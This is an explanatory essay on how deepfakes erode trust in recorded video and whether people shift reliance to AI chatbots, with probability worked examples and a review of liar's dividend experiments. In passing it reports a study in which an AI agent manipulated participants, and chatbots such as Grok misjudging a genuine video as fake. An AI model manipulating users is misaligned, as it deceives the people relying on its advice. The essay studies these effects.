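# How collapsing trust in recorded media changes reliance on AI advisors

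## Recordings, fakes and AI advisors: the question

People have long settled arguments about what happened by looking at a photograph or playing a tape. Generative AI weakens that habit, because almost anyone can now make convincing pictures, voices and video of events that never took place. The same technology also offers a possible remedy, since a person who doubts a clip can ask a chatbot whether it is real. This raises two separate questions: whether people who stop trusting recordings will start trusting AI instead, and whether they would be wrong to do so.

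In a hypothetical case, a short clip appears online two weeks before a local election. It seems to show the mayor taking an envelope of cash from a man across a restaurant table. The mayor says the clip is AI-generated. A voter with no strong feelings about the mayor watches the clip several times, can't decide whether it is real, and uploads it to a chatbot to ask. The chatbot answers that the clip is probably AI-generated.

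Real officials have already made the same denial as the mayor. In October 2026 anti-corruption police in Kerala, India, searched the home of a city councillor over an alleged demand for a bribe of ten lakh (one million) rupees. The councillor said the video of the demand was made with AI, and the investigation was still open when Manorama News (2026) reported the search. Such a denial can be true. *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mayor of College Park, Georgia, said a picture of her kissing a man in a bar was fake. A digital media professor who examined the picture for the article was almost certain she was right. Everyone and everything in it except the couple was in exactly the same position as in another, apparently genuine photo of the same scene. But people can also call a recording fake merely because it is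 convenient. *Liar's dividend* (Kellman, 2025) reports that President Trump dismissed footage of someone throwing an object from a White House window as "probably AI" after his own press team had indicated that the video was real. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. Experiments that Brookings describes found this benefit for scandals reported in text but mostly not for scandals shown on video.

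The word "clip" does not specify what kind of media the voter is looking at. A recording is a photograph, audio file or video from a device that registered the event it shows. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI generated or altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a recording of real people or events. These categories can overlap, since the College Park picture was apparently a deepfake that someone made from a recording. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) also treats distorted video as a separate category, meaning video that has lost picture or sound quality without the use of a generative model.

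Viewers can mistake distortion in a video for a sign of AI. In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself ordering coffee in a Jerusalem café to counter rumours that he was dead. Viewers doubted it because the coffee stayed still and a pocket seemed to jump, both effects of heavy compression. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called the video a deepfake. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three expert teams then judged it very likely authentic. According to the AI Incident Database, Reuters verified the place and date.

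Grok was serving there as an AI advisor, which is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that someone asks what is true or whether an item is genuine. Its makers did not primarily intend it for that, but X's users adopted it as a fact-checker, as the Atlantic Council's forensic research lab, DFRLab, observed in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). By March 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, was encouraging them to use it that way, RTÉ reported. When the British fact-checkers at Full Fact put claims to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models in 2026, they found multiple errors.

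Trust, reliance and deference are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for nearly every study of AI advice. Trust is an attitude, which the voter can report on a questionnaire. She expects the chatbot to be right and not to mislead her. Reliance is letting the answer change what she believes or does. If she thought it 70% likely that the clip was a recording, and 45% likely after reading the chatbot's reply, she relied on the chatbot, whatever she says about trusting AI. Deference goes further: she adopts the chatbot's answer in place of her own judgment. If she weighs the reply against what she noticed herself and ends up somewhere in between, she has relied on the chatbot without deferring to it.

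People's reliance on AI does not always match their trust in it. *Social Media Clones* (2025) cites work by Kreps and colleagues on a "trust paradox", in which people are more willing to use AI than their trust in its abilities would suggest. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked with a manipulative AI agent, and some then saw a disclosure of its tactics. The disclosure lowered their ratings of the agent more than their intention to follow its advice, though that intention was self-reported on a questionnaire. *Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour, because it compares people's stated trust in AI with how far their belief in a conspiracy theory moved after a conversation with an AI. Across three experiments, people with average trust moved 13 to 17 points more than a control group, and each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added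 only about two points. If the relation is linear, someone three points less trusting than average would still move between six and eleven points more than the control group. A survey showing that people distrust AI would therefore not be enough to show that they ignore it.

Looking harder at the clip will not help the voter much. A 2021 study cited in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found that people were often no better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones. Older collections of fake video also consist mostly of swapped or animated faces, whereas newer generators make the whole scene from a written description or a single starting image. In 2025 Hany Farid, a media forensics researcher at Berkeley, said that fakes had gone within a year from mostly still images to full video with sound effects, and pointed to Google's Veo 3 (Michigan Public, *As Iran and Israel fought,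 people turned to AI for facts*, 2025). By July 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance had announced a model that makes 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026). In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two face-centred collections but only 52.6% of wholly generated clips of people speaking in public. For one generator they caught 25.2%, and they called 24.0% of the matching real clips fake, so they were close to chance at telling its output from real footage. The clips were muted and five seconds long, and the viewers were mostly technical students. A voter with sound and a longer clip has more to go on, though *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) found that inattentive listeners were near chance on synthetic speech too. Suspicion is not a safe default either, because people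 also mistake real footage for fake. The 87 viewers in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) recognised only 64% of real footage as real, and reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) labelled real crisis videos "Generated" in 22.8% of their judgments.

### What the voter might do next

Suppose the voter has seen such clips for a year and concluded that video proves little. She could rely more on AI, rely less on it, turn to an established news outlet, or stop trying to find out.

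Substitution is the hypothesis that people who lose trust in recordings or news rely more on AI advisors. It is psychologically plausible. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) cites a finding by Molina and Sundar that people who tend to distrust other people are more likely to trust content that machines generate or moderate. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Chowdhury that people turn to these tools because they see them as neutral arbiters. To support substitution, a study would have to find that people whose trust in clips fell then moved further towards an AI advisor's answers than people whose trust held. Ideally, the researchers would cause the fall by showing fakes to a random half of the participants. Otherwise, the same pattern could appear because heavy users of X see more fakes and have easier access to Grok.

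Counts of questions are much weaker evidence. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that found 447,083 posts on X asking Grok to check other posts between March and September 2025. It also describes work by Zhou and Hou on Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate corrections to posts. Activity there fell below its projected trend in the three months after Grok arrived. Users may well have been replacing one checking service with another, but the decline doesn't show whether lost trust in recordings contributed, since Grok was new and users could summon it by typing its name under a post. Some of the requests were jokes, and others may have come from people who only wanted support for a view they already held and so asked an AI advisor without relying on it.

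The voter might instead link the chatbot to fake videos because of where it comes from. Google makes both the Gemini chatbot and the Veo video generator, and Grok shares its name with a video generator called Grok Imagine. Spillover is the hypothesis that distrust of synthetic media spreads to AI advisors, so that people rely on them less. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* suggests how this could happen. In its manipulation experiment, participants trusted AI in general less after dealing with one manipulative agent, whether or not they had seen the disclosure. But that distrust spread from one chatbot to others, and distrust caused by a fake video may not spread in the same way. Good evidence for spillover would be that people who see fakes then give less weight to an AI advisor's answers on matters unrelated to video, such as the size of the city's debt. If they discount only its judgments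 of clips, they may simply have concluded that clips are hard for anyone to judge.

The advantage of waiting for the local newspaper is that a reporter can gather evidence from outside the clip. She can ask for the original file, find the man across the table, or talk to the restaurant's staff. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, checked the café video by matching its beams and shelves to earlier pictures of the café's interior and asking Farid's company for a forensic analysis. If doubt about clips sends people to the news, then people who have come across fakes should visit outlets more often and change their minds more when an outlet reports that a clip is genuine or fake. Usage logs will miss some of this, because a chatbot that searches the web may pass the newspaper's finding on to the voter. The log will then record a question to an AI,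 even though the voter is also relying on the reporter.

Or she might give up on checking. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, described verifying everything as exhausting and not something everyone has the resources to do, in the lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026). If voters gave up, they would check less through every channel at once, and their beliefs would hardly change whoever delivered the verdict. A researcher who tracked only questions to chatbots could not tell this from spillover, because people would ask fewer questions in both cases. A voter who stops checking may just believe whatever fits her view of the mayor. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies online footage, told Chowdhury that people he sees arguing over clips often start from a conclusion and then look for evidence to fit it.

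All four responses can occur in one town. After the mayor's clip, 30 out of 100 voters might consult chatbots more, 30 might consult them less by the same amount, 15 might turn to the newspaper and 25 might stop checking anything. If the last two groups rarely used chatbots before, total chatbot use would barely change, and a researcher who looked only at the total would report that the fakes had no effect. The same voter can also respond differently to different claims, asking a chatbot about a celebrity's video but waiting for the newspaper when her vote depends on the answer. The useful question is therefore which people respond in which way, and to what kind of claim.

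### Trust in recordings, in news and in AI answers

Talk of a general collapse of trust also obscures the differences between at least three kinds of trust the voter might have. Trusting a recording means trusting a physical process: light reached a sensor, and nobody tampered with the file afterwards. Trusting a news organisation means relying on its people, their procedures and what they stand to lose by being wrong. Trusting an AI answer means expecting a particular system to be usually right about this kind of question. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* describes authority over what is true as passing from news outlets to social media and now to chatbots, which makes it sound like a single quantity that one source loses and the next gains.

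People trust recordings, newspapers and chatbots for different reasons, so losing trust in one need not change their trust in the others. A voter who learns how easily people can fake video has learned nothing about whether the local newspaper checks its sources or whether a chatbot can spot a fake. Her trust in the newspaper might rise if she decides that a named reporter who spoke to the people in the restaurant is now worth more than any footage, or fall if the newspaper had put the clip on its front page without checking it. Her neighbour may have given up on newspapers years ago for political reasons and still believe every phone video he sees. The same person may also trust AI answers to some questions and not others, with some reason. Farid finds chatbots good at recognising objects and patterns, such as the style of buildings or the cars typical of a place, but warns against casually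 using them to decide whether an image is authentic.

The three can still affect one another, because the sources are connected. News organisations publish recordings, so a newspaper that has shown a few fakes as real may lose readers' trust in its written reporting too. Chatbots draw on what people have written. DFRLab researchers found that Grok referred to Community Notes when users asked it to check a post, and that its answers became more consistent when it did, according to Michigan Public. A voter who no longer believes the newspaper may ask a chatbot about the mayor and receive the newspaper's reporting in the chatbot's wording. She would then say in a survey that she trusts AI and distrusts the press, while relying on both.

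## What recordings prove, and how fakes weaken them

Suppose a waiter tells a voter that he saw the mayor take an envelope. To believe him, she has to assume that he saw clearly and isn't lying. A video from a phone left filming on the next table requires neither assumption. If the mayor had taken a menu instead, the video would have shown a menu, whatever the phone's owner believed or wanted others to believe. The owner might not even have noticed the exchange. The camera feels to the viewer like an extension of her own eyes, according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*.

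Handmade pictures depend on what their makers believe and want. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) describes seeing an 1857 painting of a ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily. Rini had visited the temple and thought the painting looked wrong, but couldn't identify the mistake until a photograph revealed it. The painter had rearranged the view to improve the composition, so the scene he painted wasn't visible from any spot. Rini borrows an idea from another philosopher, Dan Cavedon-Taylor, that a photograph gives perceptual knowledge, much as looking does, while a painting gives only testimonial knowledge, which depends on the painter's skill and honesty. Rini extends the idea to audio and video.

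Even an unaltered recording shows only how things looked or sounded from one place for a limited time. The mayor's clip can't show whether the envelope held a bribe or the repayment of a loan. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination helped investigators choose between conflicting eyewitness accounts, but Rini also reports a theory that the film misled them. According to that theory, the first shot came before Zapruder started filming, but investigators tried to fit all three shots into the film.

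### How recordings keep witnesses honest

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them. Rini thinks it is reasonable to believe these reports partly because people who lie or talk carelessly lose their reputations, and recordings make it easier to catch them. Rini calls this role of recordings the "epistemic backstop".

Sometimes a recording corrects a particular falsehood. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. He resigned within weeks of having to hand over a June 1972 tape of him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Rini thinks it matters more that people who know a phone may be recording them have a reason to speak carefully, even if nobody ever plays the recording. After President Trump fired the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he had tapes that would contradict Comey's account.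 A month later he admitted that he had none. Many observers then believed Comey more. Rini suggests that Comey had a strong reason to tell the truth because he had always had to consider that tapes might exist.

There is little evidence for this quieter effect. Rini suspects that people have lied less since recording became widespread but does not measure this, and the Comey case shows at most how some observers reasoned. Rini also limits the claim mostly to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

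Rini's main fear is that a series of public disputes, which Rini calls "backstop crises", will teach people to distrust every recording. Rini worries less that people will believe fakes. In each crisis, a recording should settle the dispute, but someone plausibly claims that it is fabricated. People would eventually treat recordings like testimony, trusting them only as much as they trust the person who supplied them. Recordings could then no longer serve as an independent check on testimony, and witnesses would have less to fear from them, since they could always call them fake.

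People still believe one another after decades of Photoshop, but Rini gives two reasons why fake video may do more damage. Video is more gripping than still pictures, and machine learning lets people make false videos in such numbers that viewers may give up on judging them. Two other reasons seem stronger to me, because they concern what a doubter could do next. Someone who doubted a photograph could ask for video of the same event, but there is no stronger kind of recording to check a video against. And until recently nobody could fake a video overnight to fit a new dispute. In 2016 the Trump campaign said that no camera had recorded its manager, Corey Lewandowski, grabbing a reporter. Journalists then found two videos of it from different angles, which were convincing largely because nobody could have faked them in time.

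### The mayor's clip in numbers

Don Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, gives an account that is easier to calculate with. He argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry, using a definition of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. As Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, set it out, a signal R carries the information that S is the case if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false. How much information it carries depends on the likelihood ratio:

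P(R given S) / P(R given not-S)

Here S is the claim that the mayor took a bribe, and R is the appearance of a clip like the one the voter saw. She multiplies her odds before seeing the clip by the ratio to get her odds afterwards, so if the ratio is 1, her odds don't change.

Suppose she starts out thinking it 10% likely that the mayor took a bribe, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the bribe happened, there is a 20% chance that such a clip appears. If it didn't, the chance is 0.2%, because a convincing fake takes money and skill. The clip is therefore 100 times as likely if the bribe happened, so seeing it raises her odds to 100 to 9, or about 92%. In 1,000 towns like hers, 100 mayors took a bribe, and 20 clips appear. The other 900 mayors are innocent, and only about two clips appear.

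If cheap fakes raise the 0.2% to 5%, there are 45 clips of the 900 innocent mayors and still 20 of the guilty ones. The ratio falls to 4, and the voter's belief reaches only about 31%. The clip still triples her belief, but she should now think the mayor is probably innocent.

This holds even if the clip in front of her is genuine, as long as she can't tell. Atencia-Linares and Artiga compare fakes to harmless milk snakes, which have stripes like those of venomous coral snakes. As milk snakes become more common, a predator learns less about danger from the stripes, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. A forensic examiner who can distinguish real clips from fakes gets more information from the same file than the voter does. Fallis told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019) that in the worst case, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing". That would mean a ratio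 close to 1, and a ratio of 4 is still some way above that.

The calculation leaves out how convincing the clip looks and who posted it. It also keeps the chance of a clip about a guilty mayor at 20%, although people can make fakes about guilty mayors too. If 5% of all mayors attract a fake regardless of what they did, that chance rises to 24%, and the voter should put the probability of guilt at 35% instead of 31%.

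The probabilities are also invented, and the 5% is especially hard to estimate. The share of fakes among all videos is the wrong figure to use. Rini cites a 2019 count by the security firm Deeptrace, which found about 15,000 deepfakes online, 96% of them pornographic. The voter can learn almost nothing from those videos about how often people fake bribery. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, objects to Fallis on similar grounds, arguing that deepfakes need not make all videos less trustworthy. That seems right, and a cousin's video of a birthday party is about as trustworthy as ever. But by the same reasoning, the rate of fakes could be much higher for clips like the mayor's than for videos in general, because people have strong motives to fake anonymous footage of a politician just before an election.

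The result also depends heavily on where the viewer starts:

| Belief before the clip | After it, if fakes are rare (ratio 100) | After it, if fakes are common (ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 8% |
| 10% | 92% | 31% |
| 50% | 99% | 80% |

The first row could represent a supporter of the mayor and the last an opponent. When fakes are rare, both conclude from the clip that the mayor is probably guilty, but when fakes are common, the supporter puts the probability of guilt at 8% and the opponent at 80%. Rini predicts that opinion about a contested tape will split along party lines, and the table shows that this could happen even if everyone reasons correctly.

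A viewer's belief after watching a clip can therefore be a misleading measure of the information in it. Atencia-Linares and Artiga illustrate Fallis's argument with a video of a politician committing a crime, where the probability that the video is true falls from 0.9 to 0.5 once deepfakes are around. A viewer who ends at 0.5 has learned nothing if they were already at 0.5 before watching, but a lot if they started at 0.1, because that change takes a likelihood ratio of 9.

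Even rare fakes do serious damage by a stricter standard, that of whether viewers know what a video shows. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, draws on a thought experiment about a driver who happens to look at the one real barn in a district full of barn façades. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could so easily have been wrong. Matthews argues that sophisticated deepfakes put people who watch genuine videos in a similar position. Such fakes may be rare, but on the theory he examines, knowledge depends on how easily a mistake could have happened, not on how probable it was. The theory is framed this way to account for lotteries, where someone with a ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, although it almost certainly will. I doubt that this standard matters much to the voter,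 who can vote sensibly without knowing, in this sense, what the mayor did. She needs a sensible degree of belief, and that depends heavily on how rare fakes are.

### Faked photographs before AI

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) rejects, partly on historical grounds, the idea that recordings were ever independent of the people who made them. Nineteenth-century photographers routinely joined a sky from one negative to a landscape from another, because their materials couldn't capture both at once. William Mumler passed off multiple exposures as photographs of spirits, and after his trial in 1869 the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph any more. In 1871 Eugène Appert photographed actors in posed scenes, replaced their heads with those of members of the defeated Paris Commune, and presented the results as real pictures of the Commune's atrocities.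 In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War.

News photographers became more honest without any technical fix. Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher, who found that reporters in the 1880s commonly made up colourful details for their stories. By the late 1890s, they had made accuracy part of their professional identity and "fake" a term of abuse. News photographers later used the same language against colleagues who manipulated pictures. The change was slow, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing staged composite pictures of current events in the 1920s.

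Habgood-Coote concludes that trust in recordings rests on social practices. People who watch a video rely on others to follow the rules for making and sharing videos, just as people who read a thermometer rely on those who designed and maintain it. People broke those rules before deepfakes, by cutting footage misleadingly or presenting it out of context. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of evidence recordings provide. Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony depends on recordings, since people can check different witnesses against one another. Sorell similarly replies to Rini that recordings are not the only backstop for testimony.

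Atencia-Linares and Artiga reach a similarly calm conclusion from the study of animal signals. Senders tend to stay honest when they and their receivers want the same thing, when faking is difficult or leaves them worse off than honesty would, or when others punish cheats. Atencia-Linares and Artiga argue that all of these conditions have protected photography. They add that trusting a signal can be worthwhile even when most examples are false, provided the mistakes do little harm, as would be the case if most deepfakes showed cats doing funny things.

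The argument that recordings remain good evidence because they are hard to fake has weakened. In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, and a lot of good footage of the target. A year later, Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky". By July 2026, Cheng (2026) wrote in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* that publicly available AI tools make them in seconds. Cheng thought many were still not quite convincing, but for one generator in the study by Shykula and colleagues, viewers were already close to chance. Atencia-Linares and Artiga allowed that images could lose their force if faking became as easy as honest recording, and for short, muted clips it more or less has.

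Their other protections remain, but they work unevenly. A newspaper wants its readers to keep trusting its pictures, and it can sack a photographer who fakes one. An anonymous account that posts a clip of the mayor may want only to swing the election, and nobody can punish its owner without identifying them. Believing a fake clip of that kind is also a serious mistake. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also point out that fakers depend on honest recordings, since a fake works only while people generally believe videos, and they expect fakes and honest recordings to reach a stable balance. But each faker gets the whole benefit of a fake and bears very little of the damage to trust, so that balance could be quite bad for viewers.

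I think Habgood-Coote is right about the history but takes too much comfort from it. Habgood-Coote argues that if deepfakes were catastrophic for knowledge from video, past fakes would have been too, and people would have to doubt recordings in general. That doesn't follow if fakes are more common now, or common in different places. Deepfakes may also make only a difference of degree, but so does a fall in the likelihood ratio from 100 to 4, which changes what the voter should believe about the mayor.

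### What source, context and corroboration restore

Suppose a waiter says he filmed the clip and gives a reporter his name and the original file. Clips with a named witness are rarer, whether or not the bribe happened. If the chance of such a clip appearing is 4% when the bribe happened and 0.1% when it didn't, the ratio is 40 and the voter's belief that it happened rises to 82%. A trustworthy source can therefore restore most of the clip's lost value as evidence. But the voter now relies on the waiter's honesty and the reporter's care. Rini would say that the recording has been reduced to testimony, while Habgood-Coote would say that it always depended on people like these.

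Context is better at exposing fakes than at confirming real clips. Proof that the mayor was in another city that evening discredits the clip. Tables and wallpaper that match the restaurant are weaker evidence that the clip is real than they used to be, because a faker can start from a real photograph of the room.

Corroboration works best when it comes from something the faker doesn't control. Suppose the reporter finds that the mayor deposited a large sum in cash the next morning, and that such a deposit is ten times as likely if the bribe happened. The voter's belief then goes from 31% to 82%. A second video from another angle may add almost nothing unless it comes from someone unconnected with the first, since whoever faked one could have faked both. The two Lewandowski videos would still be good evidence today if the journalists could show that the videos came from separate people.

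Cheng compares deepfakes to the photographs that worried courts a century ago and thinks the compromises of that time offer a model. One familiar compromise was to have a witness who knew the scene swear that the photograph showed it fairly, so the photograph's credibility depended on the witness. US judges can normally exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The most prominent current proposal, from Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm, would require the side offering electronic evidence that may be fake to show that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect.

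The voter has no judge to exclude a doubtful clip, and she cannot make anyone hand over the original file. She also has to trust whoever checked the clip. Cheng asks what happens to proof in a polarised society if the people who decide the facts distrust certain sources. For a neighbour who thinks the newspaper lies, the reporter's work changes nothing, and the clip's ratio stays at 4.

Trust is hardest to restore in footage from people without social or professional standing. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States helped them confront a public that might not have taken their word. Those videos were powerful because viewers didn't have to trust the person filming. If a recording is only as credible as its source, the people who are least likely to be believed lose the most. The norms that reformed news photography are of limited help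 to bystanders, who have no professional reputation to offer.

Recordings would lose much of their deterrent effect as well. A mayor considering a bribe in a restaurant used to worry that anyone there might record it, but now the main risk is being recorded by someone the public would believe. Checking a recording also takes time. If the reporter needs three weeks to trace the file, the result will come after the election, and until then the voter has only the clip and whatever a chatbot tells her about it.

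## Calling a real recording fake: the liar's dividend experiments

While the reporter traces the file, the voter also has the mayor's statement that the clip is AI-generated. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) described two ways a guilty person could exploit deepfake technology. He can forge a video that contradicts the accusation, but someone may expose the forgery. Or he can call the genuine recording a fake, which takes no technical skill. They coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of this second lie. In the 2019 version of the paper, they expected it to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because warnings meant to protect viewers would also make such lies more believable.

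### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first experiments on this idea, with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing, mostly about race, ethnicity or gender. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* names the four politicians as the Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and the Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. None was still in office or running for it. Two of the five studies randomly assigned participants to watch a clip of about ten seconds or read a transcript of it. The other three used only text. The researchers cropped the channels' banners out of the clips so that people would react to the politician rather than the outlet.

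Participants then saw the politician's response, which the researchers had written. One version was a false denial meant to create uncertainty. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, summarizes its message as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The researchers drew on politicians such as Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister. When an interviewer asked about pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017, he replied that he had seen fake photos and urged patience.

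The other false denial tried to rally supporters. In it, the politician said that opponents would say anything to hurt him or her, but that supporters knew who was on their side. It was modeled on a denial by Jim Fouts, an American mayor who was heard on tapes insulting women and Black people. He accused his enemies of releasing "phony" tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts confirmed the recordings were real.

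| Study | Fieldwork | Participants | Scandal shown as | Responses compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| 2 | Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying, uncertainty plus a fact-check |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology, flat denial, uncertainty |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
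| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |

Finally, participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

False denials increased support for the politician when people had only read about the scandal. Compared with silence, the uncertainty denial raised support by 0.17 standard deviations across the four studies that tested it this way, and the rallying denial raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) In study 1, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, against 32 to 34% of those who read a denial. In study 4, the share was 58% among those who saw no response and about 49% among those who read a denial.

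Much of this effect came from people becoming less hostile. In study 4, 72% of members of the opposing party strongly refused to support the politician after silence, compared with 55% to 59% after a denial. But only 4% to 6% of them would support the politician after a denial, compared with 3% after silence.

Silence may be an unusually poor response to a scandal, so study 3 compared the uncertainty denial with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation beat apologising by 0.10 standard deviations. It beat the flat denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the study can't show that claiming misinformation helps a liar more than a flat denial does. Schiff and colleagues add that flat denials may work better now that people know about misinformation, but they couldn't test this.

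### Did the denials create doubt or loyalty?

The researchers expected the two denials to work on different people. Creating uncertainty would lower belief in the story, especially among independents, who have no party loyalty to guide their judgment. Rallying supporters would give members of the politician's own party a reason to stay loyal.

The results only partly separate the two. Rallying raised support for politicians most within their own party, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised support in the opposing party by 0.17. Independents responded no more to the uncertainty message than members of the politician's own party did.

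The evidence that the denials lowered belief in the scandal is mixed. Studies 1, 2 and 4 found no clear drop, but the question in those studies was whether "the story about the politician" was true, and some participants may have thought the story included the denial. Both denials lowered belief in study 5, where the question was whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician stayed silent, 44% believed so, compared with 36% after the uncertainty denial, which was designed to reduce belief, and 35% after the rallying denial, which appealed to loyalty.

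Belief is probably only part of the explanation. In study 2, people who accepted the politician's denial were no less likely than others to believe the scandal, which makes little sense if they were reasoning carefully. The ambiguous question may explain this, or some people may like a politician who fights back. Inattention is a less likely explanation because the effects were at least as large among participants who passed both attention checks. Only 37 to 44% of participants passed both in every study except study 4, where 96% did.

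### Why video seemed to resist

In study 1, neither denial raised support when participants had watched the scandal on video. In study 4, 21 months later, the uncertainty denial again failed to raise support after video, but the rallying denial raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers could not distinguish that increase from the one among participants who had read about the scandal in text.

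The failures are also less certain than they sound. In study 4, the uncertainty denial against video produced an estimated gain of 0.06 standard deviations when the question about donations was left out, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. The true gain could have been zero or about 0.16.

The text and video groups also read different denials. The text group read that the politician called the story false, while the video group read that the politician alleged a deepfake. Alleging a deepfake is a bigger claim, so some of the gap between text and video may come from the wording.

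Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for the change between the two studies. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and it used a different pool of participants. If growing awareness caused the change, that would support Chesney and Citron's prediction. But among members of the opposing party, the rallying denial worked better on people who knew less about deepfakes, which is evidence against it. That result came from scandals presented in text, though, and may not apply to video.

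### When a denial should change a viewer's mind

A denial should lower the voter's belief in the bribe only if innocent mayors deny more often than guilty ones. In the 1,000 towns with cheap fakes, 20 guilty mayors and 45 innocent ones appear in clips. If all 65 deny, the voter learns nothing from her mayor's denial, and her belief stays at 20 in 65, or 31%.

Suppose instead that 95% of the innocent mayors deny but only 60% of the guilty ones do, while the rest apologise or keep quiet. About 43 innocent mayors and 12 guilty ones then issue denials, so her belief should fall to 22%. The table keeps the innocent rate at 95% and varies the guilty rate.

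| Guilty mayors who deny | Belief in guilt after a denial | Belief in guilt if he doesn't deny |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 78% |
| 80% | 27% | 64% |
| 95% | 31% | 31% |

The last column shows why guilty mayors are unlikely to keep quiet for long. In the first row, a guilty mayor who doesn't deny looks far worse than one who lies, which is a strong reason to lie. As more guilty mayors lie, denials help everyone less, including innocent mayors. The Schiff experiments used only real scandals, so they can't show whether participants would have given more credit to an honest denial.

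The risk of being caught is the main thing that might stop a guilty mayor from lying. An essay from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, analyzes the problem this way, in terms of what would-be liars stand to gain and lose. A denial with checkable details deserves more weight because it carries that risk. A reporter can check the mayor's claim that he was in another city that evening, but not a claim that nobody can know what's true these days. A guilty man can make the second claim as easily as an innocent one, so a viewer who already knows about deepfakes should give it almost no weight.

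By this standard, the participants in study 5 were not obviously foolish. Someone whose belief falls from 44% to 36% treats a denial as about 1.4 times as likely from an innocent politician as from a guilty one. The percentages describe a group, so they only approximate one person's belief. The people who changed their minds were wrong about the facts, but they had little evidence beyond a short transcript.

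The same denial also matters less when the recording is stronger evidence. If fakes are rare and the clip alone leaves the voter 92% confident it is real, a denial like the one in the first row lowers her confidence only to 88%. If fakes are common, it lowers her confidence from 31% to 22%. That may explain part of the contrast between video and text. In 2021 few people could make a convincing fake of a politician speaking, so viewers had good reason to dismiss the claim that a video was fake, and they have much less reason to do so now.

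### A newer test with video

The Schiff experiments predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, and Williamson cautions that even the 2022 fieldwork came before convincing deepfakes were widely accessible. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) reviewed the research in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* and found no other experiments on whether people benefit from falsely calling a real recording fake. They thought the conclusion about video was premature, partly because participants had found half of the Schiff clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before.

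Their own experiment, in early 2024, used genuine clips of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas and Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their speech. The 182 participants, recruited through German-language platforms, imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.4 with the deepfake claim and 3.0 with the apology, and Comey scored 4.1 and 3.0. The average gap is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the gap Schiff and colleagues found between a claim of misinformation and an apology for a text scandal.

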